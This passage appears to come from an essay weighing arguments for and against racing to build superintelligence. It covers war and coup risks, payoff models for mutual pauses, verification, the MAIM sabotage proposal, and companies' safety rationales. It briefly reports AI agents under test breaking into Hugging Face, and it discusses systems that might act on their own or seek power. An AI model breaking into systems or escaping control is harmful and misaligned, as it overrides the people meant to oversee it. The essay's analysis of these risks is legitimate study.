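Even a builder who could control the system might be attacked before finishing it. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, China has a reason to attack American data centres before it is built. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a race to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing to build it. The United States might hide its progress, but its data centres, electricity use and supply chains would probably reveal it. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, in which case the race would be close and the American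 lead too small to leave time for safety work.

Rendall and his co-authors are less sure that a government would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. They think the danger would grow if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. Their doubts are reasonable, but they also weaken the case for racing, because leaders who don't take superintelligence seriously enough to fight over it have less reason to rush to build it.

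The third danger that Katzke and Futerman describe is domestic. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreigners, and could use it to stage a coup. A system trained simply to obey its operators would carry out an illegal order that soldiers could refuse. A race would also encourage the government to develop the system quickly and in secret, so the public would have little chance to demand safeguards. Aschenbrenner hoped that American constitutional traditions would prevent this. They might, and a defender can fairly say that the risk of dictatorship is greater in a country that already has one-party rule. But anyone who wants to build first to protect democracy has to count the risk to democracy at home.

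According to Barnett and Scher, an American national project would have to do seven things: keep its lead, keep the technology from terrorists, avoid war, overcome technical limits, avoid losing control, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent a seizure of power. If each had an independent 90% chance of success, the project would have only a 48% chance of achieving all seven. The 90% figure is invented, and some failures would be much less serious than others. A project that hit a technical limit, for example, might produce nothing. Still, people who argue for the project often defend one or two of these steps and assume the rest.

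### What a lead could buy

Defenders of building first reply that American restraint would be pointless if China did not return it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede part of this, taking no position on what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. But they argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a state can influence its rival's choice. This seems right for now, but it would be less convincing if intelligence agencies found a large Chinese programme that had continued despite serious offers to stop.

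The other reply is that a lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Racing normally reduces that time. If it doubles the speed of progress, researchers have only half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives. But a lead may still be worth having if the leader uses it at the right moment. A country that is twelve months ahead could stop development for ten months when its systems became dangerous, to study them. Researchers might learn more in those ten months than in several extra years with weaker systems.

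This is the best version of Aschenbrenner's argument, but it requires that the lead is real, that the rival cannot steal the model during the pause, and that the leader actually stops. Leaders who have raced for years on the grounds that stopping would be fatal will find it hard to stop when they are about to win. A government that makes this argument should say in advance what evidence would make it pause, and give somebody outside the project the power to enforce the pause. Rendall and his co-authors complain that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

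A country can also gain a lead by slowing its rival. Export controls on chips do this without hurrying American developers, so they create time for safety more directly than speeding up development does. However, China sees them as an attempt to hold it back, and they were the topic its delegation wanted to discuss in Switzerland. A government that uses them to gain time would be wise to state the terms on which it would relax them.

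### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Critics of racing have tried to show that even a selfish state should hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. Because a race is dangerous, they lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, which is still more than the 0 for holding back alone. Because a decisive advantage is doubtful, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But with these figures a state that races still never does worse than one that holds back, and does better if its rival races. Their conclusion therefore depends mostly on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

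*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, offers a fuller model in which two states each choose to race or to pause. Racing is faster but carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure the paper bases on expert surveys. What each state should do depends on how far ahead one of them is, how much the winner gains over the loser, how uncertain they are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and how bad an uncontrolled system would be compared with the value of winning safely. Different combinations of these factors produce four situations.

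| Situation | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause | Catastrophe looks so costly that racing offers neither side a real gain |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause | Both prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other will exploit it |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races | The leader is likely to win anyway, and the laggard sees a chance to overtake |
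| Preemption | Both race | Each fears losing more than catastrophe, especially when they are nearly level |

In a simplified version with two equal states, the choice between racing and pausing depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be. Let a safe win be worth 1, a loss 0, and a catastrophe −*C* for both states. Each state has a 50% chance of winning if both make the same choice, and a racer has a 90% chance against a state that pauses. The 15% risk of catastrophe applies only if the winner raced. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*), so pausing is better once *C* is above about 2. If the rival races, pausing is better only once *C* is above about 22. Between those values, each state should pause if it trusts the other to pause and race if it does not.

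Now suppose losing a safe race is worth 0.5, because the winner shares some of the benefits and does not dominate the loser. The two thresholds then fall to about 0.5 and 10. An American promise to share the benefits of AI and respect China's security could therefore make a pause more stable, if China believed it.

A pause is thus in a state's own interest when its leaders think that losing control would be much worse than losing the race, and when the winner's advantage is limited. Unless a catastrophe would be extremely harmful, they also need good reason to expect the other side to pause. Roussel and colleagues admit that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, but think the room is growing because more people fear uncontrolled AI. They cite open letters by scientists and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.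 The model, however, depends on how leaders in Washington and Beijing see the risk, and the letters and the American poll are weak evidence of Beijing's view. Two of the paper's seven writers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. Another, Leonard Dung, also helped to write *Against racing to AGI* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, so agreement between these three papers is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

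### A verified agreement

The most obvious milder alternative to building first is an agreement that both sides can verify. With present methods, a superintelligence project would need some of the world's largest data centres, which are hard to hide from satellites. Katzke and Futerman think whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could supplement satellite images.

Arms control is rare partly because inspections can reveal too much. A state may refuse inspectors because they might learn about its other weapons while checking for the banned one. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping the computers that train the most advanced AI systems away from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without seeing the military ones. They do not think a treaty covering all military AI would work, because military AI would look too much like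 civilian AI and countries would use both too widely.

Such an agreement might not last. If better algorithms allow people to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, or to spread the training over many small sites, counting large data centres will not be enough. Enforcement is also undeveloped. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention severe economic sanctions but admit that there are few concrete proposals likely to move a major power. Barnett and Scher want governments to start now on building the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, even if they disagree about whether to use them. This is sensible because a government that waits for obvious danger before stopping will otherwise have no way to check whether its rival has stopped too.

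The current talks are far from this. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before an incident channel can work, both countries must require companies to report serious incidents and then agree on which incidents to report to each other. Trump's opposition to any global control makes a treaty unlikely while he is president. A defender of building first can fairly say that an agreement is not available today, though neither fact shows that one is impossible.

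States can cooperate in some ways without a treaty. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share ways of preventing that. Rendall and his co-authors compare this with the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The comparison has limits, because a method that makes AI more obedient may also make it more useful as a weapon.

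### Threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed another alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each major power would warn the others that it would disable any project that seemed about to produce superintelligence. It would begin with covert sabotage, escalate to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. If the powers believed one another's threats, they would not try to build superintelligence.

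The proposal accepts that a rival's monopoly would be intolerable but denies that a state has to build first to prevent one. One advantage over a treaty is that a state can threaten sabotage without the rival's consent. But sabotage could easily lead to war. An attack on another country's data centres in peacetime would normally be an act of aggression, and the likely targets belong to nuclear powers. If projects became secure against cyberattack, a state could sabotage them only with missiles, and it might fire them because it wrongly believed that a rival was secretly training a dangerous system.

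Barnett and Scher point out that security would have to fall within a narrow range, good enough to keep advanced AI away from terrorists but poor enough to let foreign governments watch the project and disrupt it. Companies and governments will probably try to make their projects as secure as they can, which would gradually undermine the arrangement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threats work only if every important leader believes in them, and that bombing data centres does not stop progress in algorithms. They also worry that states would train AI systems to outwit powerful enemies, which may make those systems more inclined to seek power.

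They nevertheless think the idea deserves study because it might delay a race for some years. It seems most useful as a temporary measure if a rival is close to finishing and talks have failed. As a permanent policy, it would leave the world dependent on threats that become harder to carry out over time, so a state that adopts it should use the delay to negotiate.

### How AI differs from the bomb

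Advanced AI differs from the atomic bomb in several ways that matter to the argument, although people who call for a Manhattan Project for AI imply that the two raise the same problem.

A nuclear weapon can explode by accident, or the wrong person can order its use, but a human has to decide to attack with it. A superintelligence could act on its own, and much of its military value would come from that ability. Two rivals with nuclear weapons can deter each other, but they can't be confident of deterring a system that neither controls. Building a second superintelligence to counter the first might therefore add a new danger without removing the existing one.

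Civilian and military development overlap far more in AI than they did with uranium. A model that writes software for a company can also look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks. This makes it harder to say what a ban should cover and easier for each side to see the other's ordinary business as a threat. The overlap also means that a long halt in AI research might postpone a cure for a disease, which nobody expected of a delay in the hydrogen bomb. Regan and Davidovic defend developing AI for military targeting by arguing that states must protect their people, but their defence covers particular weapons and does not automatically extend to a general system that might take decisions away from humans.

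Unlike building an atomic bomb, developing AI already involves using it, and this difference affects the morality of building it most. The Manhattan Project could build a bomb and decide later whether to drop it, and a government could truthfully say that an unfinished bomb had harmed nobody. AI companies release each generation of systems to the public, earn money from it, and use it to help build the next. Even systems under test can act on the outside world, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. A state therefore cannot justify development first and consider use later. It needs rules about use from the start, including rules for what the systems do inside the laboratory.

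A stolen AI model is also more useful than a stolen bomb design. Soviet spies obtained thousands of pages about the American bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals a finished model needs only enough computers to run it. So a country that builds advanced AI first may give its rival the technology sooner than the rival could have developed it.

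Finally, governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles. Tests of AI systems are imprecise, so two governments may look at the same results and disagree about who is ahead. Both could then think they are losing, or both could think they are strong enough to win a war.

### The company version

AI companies similarly argue that if somebody is going to build powerful AI anyway, it is better for the most careful developers to be at the front. There, they can study the most advanced systems, show competitors that safety is feasible, and influence regulation. Anthropic has long justified its work in roughly this way.

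According to the argument, the company's decision to build powerful AI makes little difference to whether it arrives, because others would build it, but a large difference to how safely it arrives. These claims are in tension, and both can be true only if the company changes how its competitors behave without making them go faster. Glover's discussion of the scientist who says that someone else will do the job applies here, because a respected company that joins the race makes the work more respectable and attracts money and talent to it. Another strong competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry.

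Mythos is some evidence for the argument. A less careful company might have sold the model at once, whereas Anthropic withheld it, and the alarm the model caused helped bring the United States and China back to talks. But the episode also shows that a careful company can be the first to create the danger. How much good the restraint did depends on how soon others would have built something similar and whether they would have been as cautious.

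A company also has a weaker claim to build advanced AI than a government does. It has no duty to defend a population, and citizens cannot vote it out. It profits from the system it says it must build, so it has an interest in believing that others are close behind. It cannot deter its rivals from using their systems the way a state deters another state from using its missiles, and being ahead gives it no authority to stop them.

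The argument is strongest for a company that does things a company interested only in winning would not, such as publishing its safety methods, letting outsiders inspect its systems, and supporting rules that would bind it as well as its rivals. It should also be willing to slow down when its own tests show serious danger, even if others continue. If it would never slow down while a competitor was close, its systems might be a little safer than the competitor's, but competition would still determine how fast it developed them.
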